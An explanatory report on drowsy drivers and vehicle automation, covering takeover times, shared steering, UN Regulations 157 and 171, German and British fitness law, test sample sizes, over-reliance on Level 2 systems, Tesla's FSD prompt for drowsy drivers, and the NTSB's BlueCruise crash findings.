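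UDV concludes that 12 to 15 seconds is enough for most drivers to take over when they are tired or have been in an automated car for more than half an hour. That leaves out the slowest drivers, who matter most here, and the experiment didn't aim to produce extreme sleepiness. *Sleep and take-over in automated driving* (2020) argues that people woken from sleep need more than the few seconds found in studies of distracted drivers to adjust the seat, regain control and recover.

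Liang and colleagues propose setting the warning for each takeover:

time allowed = predicted takeover time + buffer

Suppose the car predicts that a driver who has dozed off will need 16 seconds to take over, roughly the average in the sleep experiment. If it allowed only that long, up to half of such drivers would still be taking over when the time ran out. The buffer added to the prediction has to cover slow responses as well as errors in the estimate of the driver's condition. A designer could instead have the car predict the time within which 99% of similar drivers would take over, if there were enough data to estimate it.

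The review suggests that takeovers get worse again when drivers get more warning than they need, because they may treat an early request as a false alarm. But a car can announce a planned exit several minutes ahead and request the takeover later, when the driver has the road in view and knows what to expect.

### Stronger and more informative signals

Staged takeover requests, such as a chime followed by an alarm, are less annoying to alert drivers. The sleep experiment used only staged requests, so it can't show whether they work better than a loud alarm from the start. For someone who is probably asleep, the chime may only delay the alarm.

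The signal can also indicate what the driver should do. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, had 45 people watch videos from a moving car and press buttons to change its lane or speed. Some cues indicated which kind of change was coming, and others only that one was. In half the trials, people first had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word, which simulated an interruption such as a phone call.

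People responded in 585 milliseconds after an informative cue and 628 after an uninformative one. The advantage shrank from 50 to 37 milliseconds when the word task came in between. A car at 100 km/h travels about 1.2 metres in the 43 milliseconds saved overall, a negligible time next to the several seconds a tired driver needs to look around. The cue also didn't significantly reduce errors.

Information might help a drowsy driver more than this, because understanding the situation probably takes up more of the takeover than moving a finger does. The message "Slow car ahead, brake" leaves the driver less to work out than a red steering wheel on a screen. But the experiment didn't test fatigue, and a sleepy driver may not take in a long sentence. The interruption result does support the simple measure of holding back phone calls and messages until the driver has settled into manual driving.

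### Sharing the steering

Instead of handing over all the steering at once, the car can combine its own steering with the driver's for a while. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the basic formula:

steering = λ × driver's input + (1 − λ) × car's input

The car steers alone when λ is 0, and the driver steers alone when it is 1. The value can stay fixed or change with the situation and the driver's condition.

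Suppose a bend requires four degrees at the wheel and λ, the driver's share of the steering, is 0.5. If a drowsy driver overcorrects to 12 degrees, the car averages that with its own four and steers as if for eight, which reduces the error. But if the driver does nothing, the car steers as if for only two degrees and runs wide. A fixed half share therefore makes the car steer worse when the driver is asleep. A safer design would keep λ near 0 until the driver is clearly steering, then raise it over several seconds.

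This arithmetic applies to systems that mix the two inputs electronically. In the other common design, the driver and the car both apply force to the same steering wheel, so the driver can feel which way the car is steering. That may help a groggy person find the right line through a bend, or the driver and the car may end up turning the wheel against each other.

*Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2021) compared a full takeover with a fixed half share of control in a simulator. The 32 drivers, aged 22 to 34, followed another car in misty daylight. The car in front braked very hard one second after the takeover request in the ordinary scenario, and at the same moment as the request in the urgent one.

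Sharing control increased the average safety margin in both scenarios. This margin was the shortest time left before a collision if neither car changed speed. In the urgent scenario, 26 of the 32 drivers gained more than 0.2 seconds. But the differences between drivers also grew, and several crashed while sharing control. Only one driver did clearly worse with shared control than without it, and that driver reported a much higher mental workload. The others who crashed must therefore have come very close to crashing without shared control as well.

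Drivers generally braked later when they shared control with the car, perhaps because they expected it to help. A sleepy driver might rely on that help even more. Each drive lasted only about four minutes, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test tired people or gradual changes in the share of control. Their results justify trying gradual sharing on an easy road, but not relying on it to protect a drowsy driver in an emergency.

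### Waking the driver well before the takeover

Aviation has longer experience with people napping before they take the controls. Guidelines cited by Tomzig and colleagues recommend that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. In a 2011 incident on an Air Canada flight, a first officer returned to duty less than a minute after waking. Seven passengers were injured, and sleep inertia was the main cause, according to the incident report.

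A route planner can calculate when the car will reach the end of the automated road, so it can wake the driver early. On the midnight journey, a wake-up 20 minutes before the exit would come shortly after 1:10, with about 33 kilometres left. The car could raise the seat, turn up the lights and prompt the driver for a spoken answer. It would repeat the prompt before the last service area and issue the formal takeover request at least a minute before the driver has to steer.

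Someone who wakes at 1:10 with nothing to do may be asleep again by 1:20, so a single answer isn't enough. UDV suggests giving drivers an activity that the car controls, to keep them from becoming tired. The car could end the activity when the driver has to look at the road. The activity can't replace missed sleep, though, so the car should offer to stop at the service area if the driver fails the second check.

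### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 sets the approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems, the kind of Level 3 system sold in Germany. The car must check that the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened. It must also detect at least two signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, deliberately moving the head or body, or using a control. Otherwise it warns the driver immediately and requests a takeover within the next 15 seconds.

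A Level 3 user must therefore stay awake, but that is a low standard. A driver at 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale still blinks and shifts in the seat, and could pass a check for wakefulness all the way to the exit.

The regulation requires enough time for a safe transition but sets few fixed intervals. The request must become more insistent within four seconds and include a vibration if the car is moving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds before starting the minimal-risk manoeuvre, except after a severe failure, when it may start immediately. UDV's tired drivers needed 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirror and speedometer, so a car that waited only ten seconds could begin to brake before the driver had finished checking.

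For a planned event such as the end of the approved road, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before it. At 95 km/h, the car covers 264 metres in ten seconds, then needs another 87 metres to stop at 4 m/s², the strongest braking the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre. A request about 350 metres before the end would just meet both the ten-second and braking limits. At that speed, the average person in the sleep experiment would still have been taking over after 430 metres.

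The intervals above apply to lane-keeping systems approved under Regulation 157. The UN forum for vehicle regulations had scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation for automated driving systems.

### When nobody takes over

During the minimal-risk manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. A simple system stops in its lane. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow automatic lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h, so a more capable car can try to reach the shoulder first, if there is one and there are gaps in the traffic.

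Stopping the car removes the danger that a sleeping person will have to steer, but another car could hit it from behind. A driver approaching at 130 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs about 147 metres to stop. Hazard lights are visible from much further away on a straight road, but they may not be if the car has stopped behind a bend or the crest of a hill. The approaching driver may also be drowsy and react more slowly.

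The person in the stopped car then has to act within moments of waking. Driving off means accelerating from a standstill into fast traffic, which is harder than the original takeover. Walking to the barrier means getting out on a dark motorway. Neither is a good thing to ask of a groggy person in a live lane. The car could call for help automatically, and it should not prompt the driver to continue just because they have finally pressed a button.

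A well-chosen takeover point reduces this danger, and so does a longer warning, which gives the car time to slow down gradually and move over.

### Fitness under German and British law

Germany's Road Traffic Act still treats the person who switches on a Level 3 system as the driver. That person may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to resume driving without delay, either when the car signals them to or when it is obvious that the system can no longer be used properly. The Criminal Code also makes it an offence to drive while unfit because of a physical or mental deficiency if this endangers other people or valuable property. Courts apply this to overtired drivers.

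Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls this person the "user-in-charge". While an authorised car is driving itself, the Act protects the user from prosecution for how it drives. This protection lasts only for a limited time after a takeover request, so sleeping through one can leave the user responsible. The government aims to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027. The Highway Code already requires people in self-driving cars to be fit to drive and, if the car may ask them to resume, to stay in a position to take control. It also advises tired people not to start a journey.

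Neither country sets a limit for sleepiness comparable to the limit for alcohol. A private driver who has been awake for 18 hours breaks no fixed rule by setting off at midnight, but may be found unfit after a crash. A planner can't determine whether a driver is legally fit from a drowsiness score. It also shouldn't tell a driver that the trip is legal because most of it is automated, since the law also requires the driver to be fit when the automated stretch ends.

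### How many takeovers a test needs

A test of how well tired drivers take back control has to define failure in advance. Drivers should fail if they miss the deadline for taking over, leave the lane in the first minutes of manual driving, or overlook an obvious hazard. If researchers check only whether the driver's hands reached the wheel, extremely drowsy people will pass.

Even a test without any failures leaves room for a dangerous failure rate. As in the comparison of routes, the chance of no failure in *n* independent takeovers is (1 − p)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

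(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

To claim that fewer than one takeover in 1,000 fails, a manufacturer needs about 3,000 takeovers by tired people with no failures. One failure raises the required number to about 4,740.

The published experiments are far smaller. The table shows the bound, calculated with the exact formula, that each could have supported if every takeover had succeeded.

| Experiment | Takeovers by tired or woken people | 95% upper bound with no failures |
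|---|---|---|
| Weinbeer and colleagues, extremely drowsy | 9 | 28% |
| UDV, both groups with automation | 30 | 9.5% |
| Tomzig and colleagues, woken from sleep | 47 | 6.2% |
| Needed for a claim of 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

The sleep experiment's bound is too optimistic because its 47 awakenings came from only 24 people, and someone who wakes badly once will probably do so again. If 300 people each contributed ten takeovers, the test would have 3,000 takeovers. But if results from the same person had a correlation of 0.05 (an invented value), it would need about 4,350 to be as informative as 3,000 independent ones. Repeated takeovers also give participants practice that an owner won't have at their first night-time takeover.

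Testing 3,000 tired people would take 375 nights with four simulators and two participants per simulator each night. A smaller experiment can compare designs by counting common errors instead of rare disasters. To have an 80% chance of a significant result when lane departures increase from 5% to 10% of takeovers, researchers need about 435 people in each group. These experiments all had far fewer, so their failure to find a difference between alert and tired drivers is weak evidence that there is none.

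The same people should ideally take over once when rested and once when tired, in random order and at a moment they can't predict. Researchers should also test them driving manually when equally tired, because the planner has to choose between a takeover and manual driving. The simulator can safely present sharp bends and sudden hazards. Researchers could then use a car with working controls and a hidden safety driver, on a closed track at night, to check whether people respond the same way when they believe they are really moving.

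## How automation encourages tired people to drive

The takeover experiments deliberately put tired people behind the wheel, but on real roads automation may affect how many drivers are tired. It can make an alert driver sleepy or lead a driver to stop checking the road. It can also make someone already tired more willing to set out, or to drive past the last service area.

Over-reliance means trusting automation to do more than it can. It includes neglecting to watch the road in a Level 2 car, and starting a journey tired because the driver expects the car to help. A route planner for tired drivers could make this worse, because a driver who knows that the car will find the easiest way home has one less reason to stay the night where they are.

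### Sleepiness while supervising

Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness*, compared manual driving with Level 2 automation on a Swedish motorway. Their 89 participants drove by day after a full night's sleep or at night when short of sleep. The night drives made people much sleepier, as shown by their own ratings and by measurements of their eyes and heart rate. Automation at night made them slightly sleepier still, with higher self-rated sleepiness, longer blinks and slower heart rates. By day, when the drivers were alert, it had little or no effect.

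Level 2 automation is therefore unlikely to make a rested driver fall asleep at noon. The driver on the midnight journey is already tired, and automation makes that tiredness slightly worse.

Simulator experiments have found larger effects. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* reports three of them, with 59 people in all. Each person spent about 48 minutes driving by hand and about as long supervising a self-driving car with their hands on the wheel. Electrodes recorded slow rolling eye movements, which are typical of someone falling asleep. After each drive, participants took a five-minute reaction test, in which any response slower than half a second counted as a lapse. The table gives the average numbers per person.

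| Experiment | Slow eye movements, supervising | Slow eye movements, driving | Lapses after supervising | Lapses after driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Repeat | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| With music | 5.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The lapses in the first experiment come from only nine people. In the third experiment, where people listened to their own music, supervising did not increase lapses, but it still increased the eye movements. Different people took part in each experiment, so the music may not explain why the lapses did not increase.

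Participants were following their usual routines, but activity trackers showed they had slept only about six hours a night over the previous two weeks. Many were probably short of sleep already, which may be why automation affected them more than the rested drivers in Sweden. People also tend to get sleepier in simulators than on real roads. Steering may have been keeping these participants awake, and they no longer had to steer when they were supervising the automation.

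Training doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Driverless cars may take over if humans are drowsy*, an article from The Times, reports that Ford's engineers nodded off so often while testing self-driving cars that the company dropped its plans for semi-autonomous vehicles. Ford had tried to keep them alert with buzzers and vibrating seats and steering wheels. Raj Nair, its former head of product development, blamed growing trust in the car, which he called "human nature". The article omits how often the engineers fell asleep and how long their shifts were. Ford has since changed its mind and now plans to offer eyes-off driving.

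A study of ordinary commuting found less cause for alarm. For *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (2023), Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues lent Level 2 cars to 30 people in Utah for six to eight weeks. Participants could use the automation on the motorway whenever they liked, except on one randomly chosen day a week, when they had to drive by hand. The researchers looked for yawning, heavy eyelids and nodding heads in 297 hours of video, with the automation display covered so that it couldn't influence their judgement.

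Drivers showed more signs of fatigue with the automation on than when they chose to drive by hand, but no more than on days when they had to drive by hand. If automation had been making them tired, they should have shown fewer signs of fatigue on those manual days. This agrees with the Swedish daytime result, but the study recorded only daylight commutes, so it doesn't show whether automation makes drivers tired in the small hours.

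Some Tesla owners believe that automation keeps them more alert, even on long trips. CleanTechnica's *Why Do Tesla Fans Say They Don’t Experience Drowsiness & Distraction On Autopilot?* (2021) suggests, among other explanations, that they are drowsy without noticing. That could be true of some, since drivers in *Mind the road* had drooping eyelids without feeling much sleepier. But a rested owner on a daytime trip may be right about feeling more alert with automation.

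### Checking the road less

Even a wide-awake driver can stop supervising. If a Level 2 system needs a correction once every 5,000 kilometres and its owner commutes 50 kilometres a day by motorway, the owner needs to intervene about once in 100 working days. On the other 99, a driver who looks at a phone gets to work as safely as one who watches the road, so drivers wrongly learn from experience that they don't need to supervise.

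The Utah study found some evidence of this. Drivers who received warnings from the automation received them more often as the weeks passed. Cooper and colleagues think that drivers changed how they attended to the road as they grew comfortable with the system. However, 29 of the 30 participants drove cars that gave a warning when there was too little force on the steering wheel. Those warnings indicate grip more directly than attention, since a person can watch the road closely while holding the wheel loosely.

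As a group, side activities such as texting and phone calls followed the same pattern as fatigue. They were more common with automation on than when drivers chose manual driving, but not significantly more common than on the compulsory manual days. The exception was listening to the radio, which drivers did more with automation on than in either kind of manual driving. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) cautions in a report summary that drivers may have become more comfortable with multitasking in the research cars whether or not the automation was on. In the survey described in that summary, though, drivers became more comfortable using automation without watching it closely as they gained experience.

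Regular owners say much the same. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2022), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 200 users of each of three Level 2 systems for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. They asked whether people felt comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road:

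| System | Comfortable not watching |
|---|---|
| General Motors Super Cruise | 53% |
| Tesla Autopilot | 42% |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | 12% |

The differences could come from the technology, the name or the buyers. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* points out that "Assist" suggests help for a driver rather than a replacement, and that the three groups of owners differed in age and sex. Feeling comfortable looking away also doesn't mean a driver does it. But users of all three systems reported doing more things unrelated to driving when the system was on, and many had been forced to take over suddenly, sometimes while doing something they shouldn't have been.

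At Level 3, a high rate of film-watching would be normal use. Drivers over-rely on the system at that level when they fall asleep or set out unfit to take over at the end.

### Setting out tired

There is very little direct evidence on whether people drive tired because their car has automation. Most of it is indirect or anecdotal.

In interviews, Autopilot users have reported travelling more by car and minding congestion less, partly because the trips are more relaxing. This suggests automation can change which trips people make, but it doesn't show that they make the extra trips when tired. NASA says that some pilots use the autopilot as a backup when they are sleepy. The same habit is more dangerous in a car, because a pilot usually has a colleague beside them and few obstacles nearby.

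An owner who posts as CWiley on a Cybertruck forum describes falling asleep with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) on while heading home from a 12-hour shift. He was surprised that the system didn't switch itself off. His account shows that such trips happen, but he might have driven home even in a car without FSD.

The Utah results fit the idea that tired drivers choose automation. Drivers showed more fatigue with automation on than when they chose to drive by hand, and automation didn't seem to cause the fatigue. But the same drivers used automation less in bad weather, heavy traffic and roadworks, so quiet roads may instead encourage both yawning and the use of automation.

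The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a larger study that could settle this. The project, with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, uses recordings of more than 230 drivers for up to 18 months each. One of its questions is whether drivers switch on Level 2 automation when they are becoming drowsy. This would cover tired drivers who keep driving, but recordings from inside a car can't capture the decision to stay at a friend's house instead.

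That decision could cancel the benefit of the technology. Suppose automation cuts the crash risk of each drowsy trip by 30%. If the number of drowsy trips rises by *g*, the total risk compared with before is:

0.7 × (1 + g)

The total returns to its original level when *g*, the increase in drowsy trips, is about 43%. An owner who used to drive home late seven times a year and now does so ten times has lost the whole benefit of automation. If automation cuts the risk by only 10%, an 11% increase in drowsy trips is enough to cancel the benefit.

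### When the car offers automation to a drowsy driver

In September 2025, Tesla's software began to recommend FSD, a Level 2 system, to drivers who seemed drowsy. On 11 September, a hacker known as @greentheonly published two of the messages from version 2025.32.3 (CleanTechnica, 2025). One was "Lane drift detected. Let FSD assist so you can stay focused." The other was "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD."

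MobileSyrup's *New Tesla notification suggests drowsy drivers use Full Self-Driving* (2025) called the suggestion a terrible idea and reported experts' concern that drivers could use the feature unsafely. Futurism, which credits Wired with the story, accused Tesla of inviting a horrific accident. *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, in Tesla's owner's manual, is more careful than the notification. It tells drivers to stay alert and always pay attention to the road, and cautions that the warning may not work properly in heavy rain or where lane markings are worn, which are also poor conditions for lane-keeping.

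There is a serious case for the prompt, because a driver who is drifting out of the lane is in immediate danger and a car that steers can remove that danger within seconds. Many drowsy people won't stop, as the AAA Foundation's simulator drives showed, so the alternative is often that they keep driving without help. In NHTSA's night-time experiment, drivers with a lane departure warning left their lane less than half as often as drivers without one.

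Crash statistics also support some driver assistance. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle* cites research in which collision warnings, automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring reduced the risk of a crash by 27% to 56%. But these features leave the driver steering and step in only when something goes wrong, so the figures don't show that a Level 2 system, which steers all the time, has the same benefit. Ahlström and colleagues say more research is needed on whether help with steering and speed makes up for the extra sleepiness.

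The case against the prompt is that it gives a drowsy person a task that drowsiness makes especially difficult. The driver has to supervise FSD, and the simulator experiments suggest that supervising brings out sleepiness. "Stay focused with FSD" implies instead that the system helps the driver stay focused. The message also appears when the driver might have decided to stop, and offers a way to keep driving.

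Whether the prompt helps depends on how much safer the automation makes each minute and how many people keep driving because of it. Suppose that, without the prompt, 30% of drowsy drivers stop after ten minutes and the rest drive for another hour. With it, only 10% stop. The average drowsy driving time is then:

- Without the prompt: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 60 = 45 minutes
- With the prompt: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 55 minutes

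If everyone who keeps driving accepts the offer, automation has to cut the risk per minute by at least 18% to avoid increasing the total risk. These numbers are invented, but Tesla could measure the real ones in its own cars by showing the prompt to some drivers and a suggestion to stop to others.

A better prompt would offer automation to help the driver reach a stop, such as "You seem sleepy. There is a service area in 8 minutes. I can help with steering until then, but you must watch the road." This helps with the immediate danger without encouraging the driver to continue for an hour. If the driver passes the service area, the car can suggest the next one.

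### The BlueCruise crashes

A car that holds its lane perfectly can still hit something in it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined two such crashes in 2024. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. The details below come from the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

In San Antonio, at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, the Ford hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds, as the car travelled about 167 metres, the Ford driver looked ahead for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The rest of the time he was mostly looking at the centre screen, where the car would have displayed directions to a charging station. A route planner can therefore contribute to the problem if it shows a changed route on a screen that takes the driver's eyes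 off the road.

In Philadelphia, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Ford hit a stopped Hyundai at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The collision pushed the Hyundai into a Toyota that had broken down ahead of it, and the drivers of both stopped cars died.

Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control doesn't slow down for vehicles that it has never detected moving. Ford chose this limit to avoid sudden braking for road signs and bridges, but the owner's manual doesn't specifically mention the limit. Automatic emergency braking works at higher speeds in principle, but Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like these.

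The NTSB blamed over-reliance in both cases, but it did not find that either driver had fallen asleep. It attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction, and the Philadelphia crash to alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably from a phone. In San Antonio, a photograph taken by the car two seconds before impact shows the driver with his head on or near the headrest, his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. But a single picture can catch a blink, and his recorded glances at the screen fit distraction better than sleep.

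Ford stressed that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, and called alcohol a key factor, according to ArcaMax. But in San Antonio, it was the driver of the stopped Honda who had a high blood alcohol level. Police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver. The lack of defects also isn't very reassuring if a system that works as designed doesn't brake for a stopped car. Ford told CNN that it would seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations, KTVZ reports.

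The road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened its own investigation into BlueCruise, according to WardsAuto. It had already investigated Tesla's Autopilot, mainly over whether the system did enough to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add more alerts and checks, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether those changes were enough.

These crashes are strong evidence that Level 2 automation doesn't protect an inattentive driver from hitting a stopped vehicle. They can't show how often such crashes happen, or whether automation prevents more crashes than it causes, because nobody investigates the drifts that lane-keeping corrects.

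### How well the safeguards work

BlueCruise monitors the driver through a camera on the steering column. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the system gives a warning. If the driver doesn't look back, the warning gets louder and vibration is added. Eventually the car brakes to 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane lines or there is a vehicle ahead.

A glance at the road of only 0.2 seconds resets the five-second warning timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without a warning, with their eyes off the road 96% of the time.

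The San Antonio driver received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. He looked up briefly each time, and during the last five seconds the system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. In Philadelphia, the system could have mistaken looking at a phone held in front of the windscreen for looking at the road. The NTSB recommended that Ford make the system add up repeated short distractions and distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at an object held in front of it.

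Ford designed this camera to detect distraction, not drowsiness. A separate Ford feature monitors steering for signs of drowsiness, so it works only when the driver is steering. A tired driver who switches on BlueCruise therefore loses the drowsiness warning just when supervising the system makes sleepiness more likely. A route planner that receives no warnings while BlueCruise is on shouldn't treat that as evidence that the driver is awake.

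Steering-wheel checks are even weaker. In the version of BlueCruise that requires hands on the wheel, the first hands-off warning comes after 15 seconds. A car at 70 mph travels almost 470 metres in that time. A sleeping driver's hand may also rest heavily enough on the wheel to pass the check.

If a driver ignores warnings, a lockout stops them from using the automation again for a while. Of the three systems in the IIHS survey, only Autopilot and Super Cruise had lockouts, according to Automotive Fleet, yet their users were the most comfortable not watching the road. Lockouts may still help, since those users might have been even less attentive without them. Most drivers seem willing to accept them, and InsideEVs quotes Alexandra Mueller of IIHS on the "broad acceptance" of reminders and lockouts.

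Locking drivers out of the automation for missing warnings is a particular problem when they are tired. A driver distracted by a phone can put it down and drive, but one who is falling asleep is in no condition to take over the steering. The car should therefore keep supporting the steering until it has stopped somewhere safe, and only then prevent the driver from switching the automation on again.

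**Automatic stopping** is for a driver who doesn't respond. It has the drawbacks of any stop on a motorway, and driving at 6 mph in fast traffic isn't much safer. In the Times article, Anna Anund, a Swedish sleep researcher and one of Ahlström's co-authors, describes a better response, in which a truck nearing its exit detects that the driver's eyes are drooping, keeps control and drives itself to the next services. A Level 2 car can't safely do this, because the vehicle must be able to monitor the road and enter a service area by itself.

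A limit on trip length would be easy to enforce and hard to evade. EU rules already require most lorry drivers to take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. But a limit like that would not help on the midnight journey, which lasts less than two hours, because the driver is dangerously tired from the start. A limit on hours awake would suit this driver better, but the car would need a record of when the driver got up.

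### Rules and test programmes

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets approval rules for Level 2 systems in countries that apply it. The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes, strengthen its warnings if the driver doesn't respond, and finally stop. These checks mainly test attention, so a very sleepy driver who holds the wheel and faces the road can still pass them.

The regulation also forbids manufacturers from describing a system in a way that misleads customers about its abilities. "Stay focused with FSD" would test that rule, because a driver could reasonably read it as a claim that automation restores concentration.

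Euro NCAP has gone further in its 2026 crash-test ratings, which give cars points for recognising drowsy and unresponsive drivers as well as distracted ones. Cars can also gain points for how they respond, for example by warning an inattentive driver earlier of a collision. The ratings are voluntary, but manufacturers have a strong reason to seek stars because they advertise them. The United States has no comparable federal requirement for driver monitoring, and the NTSB wants NHTSA to introduce one.

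Companies that test automated cars have more control over their drivers. In 2022 Waymo, the robotaxi company, published a fatigue programme for the specialists behind the wheel during road tests. It covers how to prevent fatigue, monitor for it during the drive, and reduce the risk once it appears. Waymo designed the programme for Level 4 tests but considers it also relevant to lower levels of automation.

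An employer can schedule shifts, pay drivers for breaks and send a replacement, but a private owner at a service area at one in the morning has no such support. A route planner can provide a little of it by including a question about sleep before a long trip and making it easy to stop, but it can't take the driver off duty.

### Signs of over-reliance in a fleet

A manufacturer can look for over-reliance in its cars' records. The most direct sign of people setting out tired is a rise in late-night trips after their cars receive an automation feature. Summer holidays could also cause a rise, so the manufacturer needs to compare these cars with similar ones that haven't received the feature.

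Suppose the share of trips that start between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m. rises from 3.0% to 3.6% in cars with the new feature, and from 3.0% to 3.2% in the others. The estimated effect is:

(3.6 − 3.0) − (3.2 − 3.0) = 0.4 percentage points

The manufacturer needs about 61,000 trips in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. It may need more, because trips by the same person tend to be similar. About a thousand cars making two trips a day would supply 60,000 trips in a month. Software updates often reach cars in stages, and if the order is random, cars still waiting for the update make a good comparison group.

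Some drivers work nights and sleep by day, so an increase in night trips doesn't prove that more people are driving tired. The car's records can help identify drivers who are likely to be tired. If the same driver made a trip at 7 a.m. and another at midnight, with only short stops between, that driver has probably been awake for at least 17 hours. An increase in such trips would be much more worrying than a general increase in night driving.

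Other records can show what tired drivers do once they are on the road:

- how many drowsiness warnings lead to a stop within 20 minutes, and how many lead the driver to switch on automation instead
- how long people drive at night without a break
- whether attention warnings per 100 kilometres increase over months of ownership
- how often drivers look up just long enough to reset the timer

Counting drowsiness warnings alone would be misleading. If they depend on steering, they stop when automation comes on, so the new feature could appear to reduce drowsiness by switching off the detector. Short video clips taken at random, with the owner's consent, would avoid this. The 1.57% share of drowsy driving from the American camera study, which Macek cites, could serve as a rough baseline. Detecting a doubling of that share requires about 1,460 clips with the feature and as many without it, ideally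 all from different drivers. The clips should come from similar roads and hours, or the comparison will have the same problem as the Utah study, where drivers chose when to use automation.

That study's compulsory manual day is worth copying. A manufacturer could ask volunteers to do without automation on randomly chosen days, announced a day ahead, and check whether they cancel late trips or start home earlier on those days. If they do, automation is influencing their decision to drive tired.

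Crash counts come too slowly, and manufacturers may not hear of every crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from NTSB investigators. The NTSB has recommended that cars with Level 2 systems automatically notify the manufacturer of serious crashes and record what the automation and the driver-monitoring system were doing.
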